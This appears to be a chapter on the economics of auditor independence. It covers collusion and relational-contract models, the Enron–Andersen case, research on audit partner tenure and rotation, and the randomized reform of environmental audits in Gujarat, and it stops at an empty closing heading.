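The random checks work only if the manager and the auditor expect them. But once the threat of an audit has persuaded the manager to clear the exit, the client would rather skip the audit and save its cost. A manager who foresees this will not take the threat seriously. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) found in *Incentives for corruptible auditors in the absence of commitment* that when the principal cannot commit to auditing and the auditor can collude with the agent, an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be completely useless.

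Suppose an audit costs the client 10 and always detects a blocked exit, and that learning of a blocked exit is worth 100 to the client. If the auditor needs a reward of 30, the client keeps 70, so an audit is worthwhile if the chance of a blocked exit exceeds 10 ÷ 70, or about 14 per cent. If the auditor needs 80, the client keeps only 20 and the chance must exceed 50 per cent, so the manager can block the exit almost half the time without prompting an audit. If the auditor needs 90 or more, the client doesn't gain from an audit however often the manager blocks the exit.

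In this example, a heavier penalty for the blocked exit can leave the client worse off. If the manager's loss rises from 100 to 150 and the client gains nothing from the increase, the familiar auditor needs a reward of 120, which is more than the information is worth. Khalil and Lawarree likewise find that an auditor who is easy to compromise may not be worth using, even with very stiff sanctions on fraud. The client then has a reason to want an independent external auditor whom the manager would find hard to collude with.

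Khalil and Lawarree derive the cost of collusion from the risk that someone will discover it later, rather than assuming that side deals lose a fixed share of their value. They use this to justify reforms that penalise chief executives for audit fraud. This is consistent with the warning about harsh penalties, which raise the value of silence when they punish the original fault but lower it when they punish buying silence. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a later inquiry will expose the deal and cost the manager 500, he will give up at most 50 for silence instead of 100, and the familiar auditor's reward will fall from 80 to 40.

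### Promises that no court will enforce

An auditor could not go to court to enforce a client's promise of a promotion or a manager's promise of a favour. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001; published 2002) examines when people keep such promises. It counts internal auditing among the formal processes that one often can't understand without knowing the informal agreements around them.

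Their model has an upstream party that makes something and a downstream party that wants it. Both can see how good the product is, but neither can prove it to a court. The downstream party promises a bonus for good work. Either side can break the agreement, after which the other never trusts it again and they fall back on dealings without informal promises. Both sides are neutral towards risk, and they expect to deal with each other forever or until some random date. The agreement holds if:

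Greatest total temptation to break it ≤ yearly gain from the relationship ÷ r

Here r is the interest rate, and the gain is how much more the two parties get each year than they would under the best arrangement still open to them after a breach. At 10 per cent, a gain of 5 a year is worth 50 today, so it can support a promise as long as breaking it would bring no more than 50.

Who owns the audit report affects how much a brand gains by breaking a promise to pay for thorough work. Suppose a brand promises 80 for a thorough report that is worth 100 to it and 20 to anyone else. If the auditor is an employee, the brand already owns the report, so it saves the whole 80 by refusing to pay. If the auditor is an outside firm that owns the report, the brand must still bargain to buy it. Baker and colleagues assume that the two sides split the difference between 100 and 20, which gives a price of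 60, so the brand saves only 20 by breaking its promise. If the relationship is worth 50 to the brand in either case, it will keep its promise to the outside firm but not to the employee. Baker and colleagues therefore expect larger performance payments for contractors than for employees.

An outside firm that has agreed to deliver a report for 80 may be tempted to go back on the agreement if another buyer offers 90, because the bargaining price then rises to 95. An employee can't sell the report, because the brand owns it. Baker and colleagues therefore favour integration, which here means that the brand employs the auditor, when the work's value to others varies widely. A contractor may also waste effort making its work more attractive to others so that it can bargain harder. For instance, an audit firm might spend time in the factory on questions that interest other brands.

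Baker and colleagues show that, in their model, a brand can't combine the advantages of an employee and an outside firm by hiring an inspector and paying bonuses that match what the firm would earn. The brand would be too tempted to withhold the bonuses. They offer the result as partial support for the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that a company cannot copy the market's incentives and intervene only when it would do better. He reasoned that if this were possible, one enormous company would do everything.

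Audits fit this model imperfectly. The brand owns its employee's notebook, but it can't claim what the employee saw and never wrote down. An employee who leaves a blocked exit out of the notebook can therefore still sell their silence to the manager. The model also assumes that both parties can see how good the work was. A brand may learn that an audit was poor only after a fire, and a bonus for thoroughness has little effect if the brand can't tell which audits were thorough.

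### Honest work and favours by the same mechanism

The condition for keeping an informal promise applies to both the auditor and the manager. Suppose the manager promises favours that will cost him 90 over the coming years if the auditor omits the exit today. Once the clean report is out, he could save 90 by breaking the promise. If the auditor's continued goodwill is worth 10 a year to him, it is worth 100 at an interest rate of 10 per cent, so he keeps his word. If the auditor will never return, that goodwill is worth nothing, so the auditor has no reason to believe him. This may explain why 80 per cent of the value gets through in a lasting relationship and only 30 per cent in a single visit.

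The deal weakens quickly if the auditor might leave. If there is a one-in-four chance each year that the auditor will move elsewhere for good, the goodwill is worth only about 21 to the manager, and he can no longer credibly promise favours that cost 90. A known departure date weakens the deal further. The manager has no reason to pay in the last year, so the auditor has no reason to keep quiet then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the deal can fail from the start.

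However, the client's promises weaken in the same way. Suppose the auditor is an employee and the relationship is worth 5 a year to the client, or 50 in total. The client can then credibly promise a reward of up to 50, which is enough for an auditor who visits each factory once and needs 30, but not for one who stays at one factory and needs 80. If the auditor instead has a one-in-four chance each year of leaving the client's service, the most the client can credibly promise falls to about 11, which is too little for either.

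The choice therefore depends on whom the auditor has a lasting relationship with. If a brand keeps an inspector for twenty years but sends them to a different factory each week, the inspector has good reason to trust the brand and little reason to trust any manager. A regular outside firm can do something similar by sending different people each time, though a manager might still make a deal with the firm itself. A factory employee can't separate the two relationships so easily, because the manager who would rather not see the report may also control promotions. Replacing the whole audit firm every year breaks up collusion, but the client must then put any reward into a written contract or rely on the firm's concern for its reputation with other clients.

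### The case for employing the auditor, and the case against

Since Ronald Coase raised the question in 1937, economists have asked why companies do some work themselves and buy the rest. Williamson's answer focuses on transaction costs, the trouble of writing contracts, checking performance and settling disputes. When these costs are high, a company may do better to employ people and direct them. Palmarozzo, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel apply this kind of reasoning in a chapter on brands that audit their suppliers.

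A brand can't easily observe the quality of an audit, and if the audit misses something serious, the brand suffers most of the harm to reputation. In an invented example, an extra day in the factory costs 500 and reduces the chance of a scandal by one percentage point. A scandal would cost the brand 200,000, so the day is worth 2,000 to it. The audit firm would lose only 10,000 in future business, so the day is worth 100 to the firm. If the firm works for a fixed fee, it will skip the extra day, even though the brand would gain four times what the day costs.

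The brand could require the extra day in the contract, but that wouldn't ensure the auditor spent it inspecting the factory. To win damages for careless work, the brand would have to prove that a careful auditor would have found the fault. An employee doesn't gain the 500 by ending an inspection early, because the salary stays the same. The brand can also decide where its inspector goes and send a colleague along to observe. Employees can still be lazy, and a brand that never checks their work will benefit little from employing them.

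All this assumes that the brand wants to know about violations. A brand that audits mainly to deflect criticism can use its control over the inspector to keep them quiet. Within a brand, the compliance department may also want a full list of violations while the buyers want the order shipped on time. If the buyers have more influence over promotions, the inspector has a reason to report less.

In DeAngelo's account, an outside firm has a reason to report faults because it could lose its other clients if it hid one. An employee also lacks this incentive, because nearly all of an employee's income comes from one employer. A professional qualification can partly replace it if the employee would lose the qualification for hiding a fault. The argument for using an auditor who isn't an employee is strongest when the people relying on the report have reason to distrust the employer.

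Adding an in-house auditor can create an opportunity for collusion, even when the employer wants honest information. The dissertation *Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure* weighs this risk against the losses that internal controls prevent. When employees can collude easily, controls reduce the total expected payments to the employer and the employees, although they may raise expected output. For example, adding an inspector who soon becomes friends with the factory manager may be worse than not adding one.

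### What the theories predict

The table shows how the three lines of reasoning apply to the common arrangements, assuming that a buyer selects and pays the outside firms.

| Arrangement | Collusion models | Relational contracts | Transaction costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the auditee | Favours are reliable, so honesty needs a large reward or random outside checks | Management can sustain honest reports or silence, whichever it prefers | Cheap and well informed, but outsiders cannot direct the work |
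| Buyer's own auditor, always at the same factory | The required reward rises as the auditor and manager come to trust each other | The buyer's promises compete with the manager's | Good control over effort |
| Buyer's own auditor, moved between factories | A small reward suffices | The buyer's promises last and the manager's do not | Good control over effort, but more travel and less local knowledge |
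| Long-term outside firm | The required reward rises if the same people return | The buyer can credibly promise larger bonuses than to an employee, if it can judge the work | The firm may cut corners, though the buyer can learn to judge it |
| One-off outside firm | A small reward suffices | Neither side can rely on informal promises | Greatest risk of careless work, because the firm gains little from pleasing the buyer |

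The theories differ most clearly on one-off outside firms. In collusion models, such a firm is the easiest to keep honest, while in transaction-cost reasoning it is the most likely to miss things. Both could be right about the same firm, because the collusion models are about the probability of reporting faults and the transaction-cost argument is mainly about the probability of detecting them, the two probabilities in DeAngelo's definition. If collusion is the main danger, the buyer's own auditor at a single factory should report a smaller share of the existing faults with each visit, but if carelessness and inexperience are the main danger, that share should hold steady or rise as the auditor learns where to look. A falling count of reported faults would not show which danger is greater, since the factory may have fixed them.

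## Do financial auditors report less about long-standing or valuable clients?

In theory, a long or lucrative relationship with a client can improve an auditor's reports or weaken them. People who expect weaker reports often cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002), another $27 million for consulting. Rick Antle, whose 1984 model treated auditors as self-interested, told the newspaper that auditors lose clients if they refuse them too often but could end up in jail if they always agree. He thought there was too little information yet to say whether the fees had swayed Andersen.

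In February 2002 a committee of Enron's board, led by the law professor William Powers, reported on partnerships that had traded with the company. To get assets off its books, Enron sold them to partnerships called LJM. It bought the assets back in five of seven sales, sometimes within months. The LJM partnerships claimed a profit on every deal, even when the assets seemed to have lost value. According to *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, in the Los Angeles Times, the committee found that such transactions had inflated a year's reported earnings by almost $1 billion.

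CNN (2002) quoted the committee's finding that Andersen gave extensive advice on the structure of some of these transactions and billed $5.7 million for its advice on LJM and another partnership, Chewco. Andersen was therefore auditing the results of its own advice, one of the situations that SEC staff look for when they assess independence. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), the committee saw evidence that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities" in the audits or in its duty to raise concerns with the board.

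Andersen (2002) dismissed the Enron board committee's report as a "self-review" by a company trying to shift the blame from its executives and directors. The objection was self-serving but had some merit, because the committee belonged to the board whose conduct was in question. The exhibits in *Senate Hearing 107-511* include presentations on high-priority areas of financial reporting risk that Andersen gave to Enron's audit committee in May 1999 and May 2000. Andersen had thus told the directors something about the risks, though listing risky areas is a much weaker step than refusing to approve the accounts.

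The Enron case can't show which of several possible causes mattered, because they were all present at once. Besides the consulting fees and the advice on deals, there may have been pressure over who worked on the audit. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) cites Andersen's removal of a partner, Carl Bass, from its Enron work as an example of what can happen when a partner resists a client's accounting. It also cites KPMG's removal of Ronald Safran from the audit of Xerox after he challenged how the company recorded revenue. That example is less clear-cut, because Safran later settled with the SEC over his own role in the 1998 and 1999 audits.

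A single scandal also can't show whether consulting fees make audits fail. For that, researchers need to compare how often audits fail with and without such fees. Suppose one audit in a thousand fails as badly as Enron's, whether or not the auditor also sells consulting. If half of all large companies buy consulting from their auditors, about half of the scandals will involve a consulting fee, and the fee will look like the cause in each one even though it has no effect on the failure rate.

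### The rules that followed

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US Congress barred audit firms from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and internal auditing. The company's audit committee must approve in advance most services that the act still allows. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms.

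The act also tightened the limits on how long individual partners, the senior accountants who lead audits, could serve a client. The American profession had required lead partners to rotate since the 1970s. Before the act, they had to leave a client after at most seven years and stay away for two. Under the SEC's rules, as Gipper and colleagues described them in 2017, both the lead partner and the partner who reviews the work must leave after five years and stay away for five. The audit firm itself may stay indefinitely.

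The scandal at the Italian food company Parmalat became public in 2003. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez write that its auditors had failed to uncover massive transfers between the company and the family that controlled it. The European Union adopted a new audit directive in 2006. In 2014, it expanded the directive's requirements and adopted a regulation that limits how long both audit firms and their partners may serve a client. A firm may audit a listed company, bank or insurer for ten years. Member states may extend this to twenty years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or twenty-four if it appoints joint auditors. Lead partners must leave the audit after seven years.

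The regulation also bans a list of non-audit services and caps the fees for the rest at 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If Enron's audit fee had stayed at $25 million, such a cap would have limited Andersen's other fees to $17.5 million.

### How researchers measure audit quality

To test whether such rules address a real problem, researchers need to recognise a bad audit. They can't observe the chance that an auditor detects and reports a fault, so they rely on indirect measures. Gipper and colleagues applied most of the common ones to 17,903 annual audits of 3,333 US public companies between 2008 and 2014. The six largest audit firms carried out these audits, and the companies made up about 85 per cent of US market value. The PCAOB gave the researchers confidential data on partners, working hours and inspections.

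| Measure | What it records | Frequency in the US sample | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The company corrects accounts that the auditor had approved | 17% of company-years | Errors that nobody discovers do not count |
| Going-concern opinion | The auditor warns that the company may not survive | 1.4% of company-years | An auditor may issue one mainly to protect itself |
| Control-weakness opinion | The auditor reports a serious weakness in the company's internal controls | 2.9% of company-years | A rise may reflect worse controls or a stricter auditor |
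| PCAOB inspection finding | Inspectors find too little evidence to support the auditor's opinion | 34% of inspected audits | The accounts may still be correct |
| Abnormal accruals | Earnings differ from cash flow by an unexpected amount | A continuous measure | Unusual businesses have unusual accruals |
| Audit adjustment | The auditor has the company change its accounts before publication | Not used | Clean books and a lax auditor both produce none |

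Accruals are probably the most widely used of these measures and also the most indirect. A company that ships goods in December and collects the money in March records the profit in December, so its earnings that year exceed its cash flow. The difference is an accrual. Most accruals are legitimate, but a manager who wants to report higher profits can record sales too early or assume that too many customers will pay. Researchers estimate a company's normal accruals from its growth and equipment, and treat the rest as abnormal. If a company with assets of 1,000 has earnings of 80 and cash flow of 50, its accruals are 30. If its estimated normal accruals are 20, the abnormal part is 10, or 1 per cent of assets.

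An auditor who forces a company to write off doubtful debts can produce a large negative abnormal accrual. Many researchers, including Gipper and colleagues, treat any large abnormal accrual, positive or negative, as evidence that the auditor gave managers too much freedom, so they can mistake a strict auditor for a lax one.

The timing of restatements can also make results hard to interpret. If a new partner finds an old error and the company then announces a restatement, the announcement reflects badly on the old audit and well on the new one. Gipper and colleagues therefore recorded the years with misstated accounts separately from the years in which companies announced the corrections.

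Inspectors examine the auditor's work directly, but they cover only about a tenth of the audits. The audit firms' own inspectors found problems in 26 per cent of the audits they checked, compared with 34 per cent for the PCAOB, even though the firms also counted minor lapses such as missing documentation. The PCAOB chooses many audits because they look risky, so the firms' lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that they are easier on themselves.

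### Does quality fall as the auditor stays longer?

A survey by Gipper and colleagues shows that studies of individual partners have reached contradictory results. Carey and Simnett (2006) found that audit quality fell as partners stayed longer, while Chen, Lin and Lin (2008) found that it rose. Chi and Huang (2005) found that it rose and then fell, as one would expect if learning matters most at first and familiarity later.

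Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) studied audit firm tenure and found lower-quality accounts in the second and third years of an engagement than in the fourth to eighth, but no decline from the ninth year onwards. These results support the worry about inexperience more than the worry about long relationships.

In the US data, Gipper and colleagues found almost no relation between audit quality and how long the partner had served. When they compared companies in the same industry, abnormal accruals fell over a partner's term, which suggested that quality was rising. But the relation was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the audit firm's own rating of each client's risk, how long the firm had served the client and other features of the client's business. It shrank further when they compared each company only with itself in other years. The apparent improvement had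 come largely from differences between companies, which helps to explain the earlier disagreements.

Noisy measurements probably don't explain why the study found no effect, at least for accruals. The researchers say they could have detected a change of 0.07 per cent of assets for each year that a partner stayed, which is $700,000 a year for a company with assets of $1 billion.

One result from Gipper and colleagues, however, suggests that audits get worse the longer a partner stays with a client. The rate of major problems found by the audit firms' own inspectors rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points with each year of a partner's tenure, from an average of 8.8 per cent. Over the four years between a partner's first and last audit, that would add about three points, an increase of roughly a third. The estimate has a p-value of 0.093, so it could easily be due to chance, especially among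 so many tests. The peer-reviewed version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, still concludes that quality does not decline on average.

That conclusion applies only to partners who must leave within five years. Carey and Simnett found that, in Australian companies, partners who had served for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a distressed company might fail. Both findings could be correct, since a partner may become too comfortable with a client in the eighth year without having shown any sign of it by the fifth. This can't be tested on American partners, because none of them stays that long.

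An audit becomes more profitable over a lead partner's five-year term, because fees drop when a new partner takes over and then rise, while the hours worked start high and decline. According to quasi-rent theory, this should make the auditor keener to keep the client. But the median lead partner spent only 293 hours on an audit, or about 4.5 per cent of the total, so other team members could catch much of what an overfamiliar partner missed or excused.

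### Replacing the partner

The best-known evidence in favour of rotating partners comes from China, which adopted a rotation rule in 2003. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese data on audit adjustments, which show the auditor both finding a fault and insisting on a correction. Researchers can rarely see this. The study found more adjustments in the departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first year.

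A new partner notices things that the predecessor had stopped questioning, which would explain the increase in the new partner's first year. The increase in the departing partner's final year may occur because that partner has less to gain from pleasing the client, or because they know a colleague will soon read the files. If the second explanation is right, a rotation rule improves audits even before the new partner takes over.

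Chinese audit partners could return to former clients after two years, however, and some did. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* finds that returning partners treated these clients more favourably when deciding whether to issue modified opinions, which depart from the standard clean report. Partners were also more likely to return to companies that had larger audit adjustments just before the two years ended. Such a company might want its old partner back because the replacement had been strict, or because the old partner understood its troubled accounts. CUHK Business School adds that close connections between incoming and outgoing auditors in China may undermine rotation. A new partner who owes the previous one a favour is less likely to expose that partner's mistakes.

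Gipper and colleagues found little benefit from a fresh look in the United States. Companies announced more restatements in the first two years after a change of partner, which is consistent with new partners uncovering old errors, but the other measures barely changed. At large clients, the new partner may not bring a very fresh view. Total partner hours rose in the outgoing partner's final year while the lead partner's own hours fell, which suggests that the successor was already working on the audit. This practice, called shadowing, preserves knowledge of the client but also lets the old partner pass on their view of the accounts.

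The Chinese and American results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The Chinese data include adjustments, which show errors that a new partner corrects before publication, but the American data do not. Still, if American partners caught more errors around a rotation, companies should later have restated fewer of those years' accounts, and Gipper and colleagues found no such pattern. They suggest that strict oversight and the threat of lawsuits in the United States may already stop the decline that rotation is meant to prevent. If so, rotation would matter more where those pressures are weak.

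### Replacing the whole firm

Companies in the United States rarely change audit firms. Gipper and colleagues counted 431 changes of firm, or 2.3 per cent of company-years, against 3,852 changes of partner. The new firms charged less and worked more hours in their first year, then recovered most of that cost over the following years.

In their first year with a client, new audit firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The PCAOB was also more likely to find fault with their audits. In DeAngelo's terms, new firms may be more willing to report faults but worse at detecting them. Gipper and colleagues attribute both results mainly to unfamiliarity with the client and to procedures that are not yet fully in place. When the lead and review partners left together but the firm stayed, reports of control weaknesses also became more common, without a matching rise in inspection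 findings. Replacing the partners may therefore bring some of a new firm's candour while losing less knowledge of the client.

American companies usually choose when to change audit firms, and they may do so because something has gone wrong. Italy offers a better test because it made listed companies change firms every nine years long before the EU regulation. Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015) found that the quality of these companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the new firm's term. Johnson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, but in Italy the law set the date of the change. On this evidence, a mandatory change lowers the quality of reported earnings for several years while the new firm learns about the company. Mandatory changes could still be worthwhile if they prevented a few very large frauds,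 which are too rare to affect the averages in these studies.

### Do auditors go easy on their biggest clients?

A long-standing client is valuable to an auditor, but so is a new client that provides much of an office's income. The Australian profession's guidance suggested a rough limit of 15 per cent of an office's fees from any single client.

Reynolds and Francis tested whether auditors treat valuable clients more leniently, using 6,747 US companies that the largest accounting firms audited in 1996. They identified the local office responsible for each audit from the letterhead on the report, and found 499 offices with between one and 139 public clients each. They then looked at the 2,439 companies that were losing money or spending more cash than they took in, of which 224 (9.2 per cent) received a going-concern opinion.

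Reynolds and Francis found that a struggling company was more likely to receive a going-concern warning if it mattered more to its audit office, after they accounted for the risk of bankruptcy, recent losses, changes in debt and the company's absolute size. This is the opposite of what would be expected if offices protected their valuable clients. Larger clients in the wider sample also had smaller accruals, which suggests that auditors gave them less room to manage their earnings. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors feared damage to their reputation from a large failure more than losing the fee.

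The finding is weaker than it first appears. Audit fees were not yet public, so Reynolds and Francis estimated a client's importance by dividing the logarithm of its sales by the total of these logarithms for all the office's clients. With sales in millions of dollars, a client with sales of $1 billion counts only three times as much as one with sales of $10 million, although it is a hundred times larger. With sales in thousands, it counts one and a half times as much. The measure may therefore understate how much an office depends on a very large client.

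Going-concern opinions also test auditors where silence is most dangerous for them, because if a company collapses a few months after a clean report, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning. Hidden partnerships such as LJM could go unnoticed for much longer. The accruals result is more relevant to that kind of problem, but accruals are a poor guide to what an auditor knew.

Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent the draft to the SEC in September 2000, when it was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients. He acknowledged that the study was not about consulting but argued that it weakened one reason for the ban, because dependence on fees did not seem to make auditors lenient. The failure of Andersen's audit of Enron came to light the following year. One failed audit is compatible with a favourable average across 499 offices, but it suggests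 that an average is the wrong measure when a single failure can do so much damage.

### Do consulting fees make auditors more lenient?

From 2001, US companies had to disclose what they paid their auditors, which let researchers test the effect of consulting fees directly. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that spent relatively more on non-audit services had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' earnings forecasts. Narrowly reaching a target is suspicious because a small accounting choice can be enough to reach it. The paper appeared soon after Enron's collapse and seemed to confirm what many people already believed.

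Other studies soon challenged this finding. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) adjusted the accruals for each company's financial performance and found no systematic sign that companies with high non-audit fees were inflating their earnings. The adjustment matters because a fast-growing company may buy a lot of consulting and also have unusual accruals, without one causing the other. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that companies with high non-audit fees were no less likely to receive going-concern opinions.

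Part of the dispute was about how to measure the threat. One common measure is the share of all fees that comes from non-audit work. For Enron this was $27 million out of $52 million, or about 52 per cent. A small company that pays $40,000 for its audit and $60,000 for tax advice has a share of 60 per cent, but no large accounting firm would risk its reputation to keep such a small client. The total fee tracks the auditor's financial stake more closely, but it also rises with the company's size and complexity.

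The kind of service also matters. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found that companies that bought more tax services from their auditors had fewer restatements, perhaps because the auditor learned about the business from the tax work. They found no clear link between restatements and fees for designing financial systems, a service Congress had already banned, but fees for some unspecified services were associated with more restatements. These results give little support to the idea that all non-audit income corrupts an audit. They are less informative about Enron, where Andersen advised on transactions that it then had to judge.

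### Auditors and clients choose each other

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because an audit relationship lasts only while both sides want it to, so the long ones are not a random sample. Suppose 100 relationships begin, 20 with careless audits and 80 with careful ones. Careless audits lead to a restatement 30 per cent of the time and careful ones 5 per cent, so the average is 10 per cent. If 15 of the careless relationships end within five years and the rest survive, the average falls to about 6.5 per cent, although no auditor has improved. A researcher who compared new relationships with old ones would conclude that tenure raises quality.

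The bias is reversed if companies get rid of strict auditors. The auditors who stay are the lenient ones, so long tenure looks harmful even if no auditor becomes more lenient over time.

*Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, by Gipper and colleagues, examines 3,852 changes of partner, of which 1,467 (38 per cent) came before the five-year limit. It links early changes to restatements and inspection findings, especially at larger clients and among less experienced partners, but finds no such link when a retirement or promotion explained the change. Audits had more problems before an early change, and problems did not increase in the successor's first year. This fits better with audit firms removing partners whose work had gone wrong than with companies mainly driving out strict partners, in which case audits should have been better before the change and worse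 after it. The average could still include a few partners who were removed for being strict, as Bass apparently was.

The selection problem also affects the evidence on large clients. An audit office that would depend heavily on one company has a strong reason to investigate it before accepting the work, and may turn it away if its accounts look risky. The large clients that remain would then have small accruals because they were already honest.

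Mandatory rotation helps researchers because the law sets a deadline for each change, regardless of how the relationship is going. It is only a partial solution, because the audit firm still picks the next partner and can move the current one early. Even under the Italian rule, the company chose the next firm and could pick one it expected to be lenient. To separate the effect of a relationship from the reasons it began, researchers would need to study auditors the company had not chosen.

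## What happens when the audited firm no longer chooses and pays its auditor?

In 2009, the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat let a team of economists decide by lottery which factories would keep hiring their own environmental auditors and which would be assigned one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements at the same factories. Researchers who study company accounts can rarely tell whether an auditor has hidden a fault, but in Gujarat a second team could measure the same chimney again.

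### How plants bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996 because official inspections were failing to control pollution. A plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured what the plant released into air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB). A plant that submitted no audit risked being shut down and losing its water and electricity.

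The court added several safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. Each of its teams could audit at most 15 plants a year and needed a new certificate every two years. If the regulator found a report inaccurate, the firm could lose its certificate, and its reports for other plants could become void. The firm therefore risked losing other clients, a threat that DeAngelo expected to keep auditors honest.

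Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Rotating auditors could do little while the plant picked the replacement, and auditors faced little risk to their other business because the regulator rarely checked their work.

The low price of audits also suggested that something was wrong. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. But auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), and plants that disclosed what they had paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees. At such prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples and sending them to a laboratory. Shilling and shirking therefore went together, since the plant got a clean report and the auditor saved most of the cost of producing a true one.

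### The lottery and the four changes

The experiment covered the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues started with 633 small and medium-sized plants that seemed to need an audit, and randomly assigned half of the plants in each region to the new system. They then applied the same eligibility criteria to both groups, which left 473 plants, 233 in the new system and 240 in the old one.

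The new system changed four things. The accuracy bonus began in the second year, and the other three changes applied from the start.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The plant chose an auditor | The researchers assigned one at random from the certified firms that had volunteered |
| Payment | The plant paid whatever price it could agree | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
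| Checking | Very little | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

The repeated readings, called back-checks, covered the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this kind, so they could not win business from them. Auditors knew they had a one-in-five chance of a back-check but not where it would happen. In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for a bad result.

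To set the bonus, they took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant, and divided it by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely those readings vary. They averaged the results separately for water and air, and then combined them:

Accuracy score = (average water difference + average air difference) ÷ 2

A score of zero means the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

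### Readings just below the limit

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants in the old system, where auditors did not expect them. The results were clearest for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in the smoke from a plant's boiler, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit, with 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

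The true readings did not cluster below the limit in this way. If the clustering had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning their smoke just enough to comply or the regulator setting a limit that most plants could barely meet, the true readings would have clustered there too.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who wants to protect a client has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. More likely, many auditors took no measurement and wrote down a figure within the legal limit that would not attract attention.

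In the new system, auditors reported far more violations.

| Measure, end of the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of legal readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Average understatement by auditors, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

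False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported plants as just below the particulate limit nearly three times as often as back-checks found them there.

### Cleaner plants, but only the dirtiest

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 per cent in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

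A fifth of a standard deviation is large here because pollution varied so much between plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, which indicates how much oxygen a plant's waste will remove from a river, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre where the waste received no further treatment. The legal limit there was 30.

The estimate is less certain than the results on reporting. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap those readings. They give reasons to think the readings were genuine, including the same plants' past violations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

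The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The GPCB's penalties help to explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent. Very dirty plants therefore had much more to lose from a truthful report than slightly dirty ones did.

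Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner air and water. They call the figures tentative because the estimated harm from each unit of pollution may be wrong for Gujarat.

### The same auditors under both systems

The new system might have attracted the more honest audit firms. To test this, the researchers looked at firms that worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Across all firms, auditors in the new system were 15 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading. The gap was 18 points when the researchers compared each firm only with itself.

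This makes it hard to explain the results by the auditors' character or skill. It also counts against the idea that audit firms became honest because they earned more, since a firm could have spent the extra income on careful work at every plant it audited. An audit firm's general reputation for honesty may therefore be a poor guide to a particular report unless the reader knows who hired the firm for that job.

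The comparison holds the audit firm constant, but not the plants. In the new system a lottery assigned the firms to plants, while in the old system plants had picked these firms themselves, perhaps for their leniency. The plants in the two systems looked similar on the characteristics the researchers could observe. A stricter test accounts for real differences in pollution by comparing each auditor's reading with the back-check at the same plant. On that test, the same firms understated pollution by 0.15 standard deviations less in the new system, but fewer plants had back-checks and the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

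### Which of the four changes did the work?

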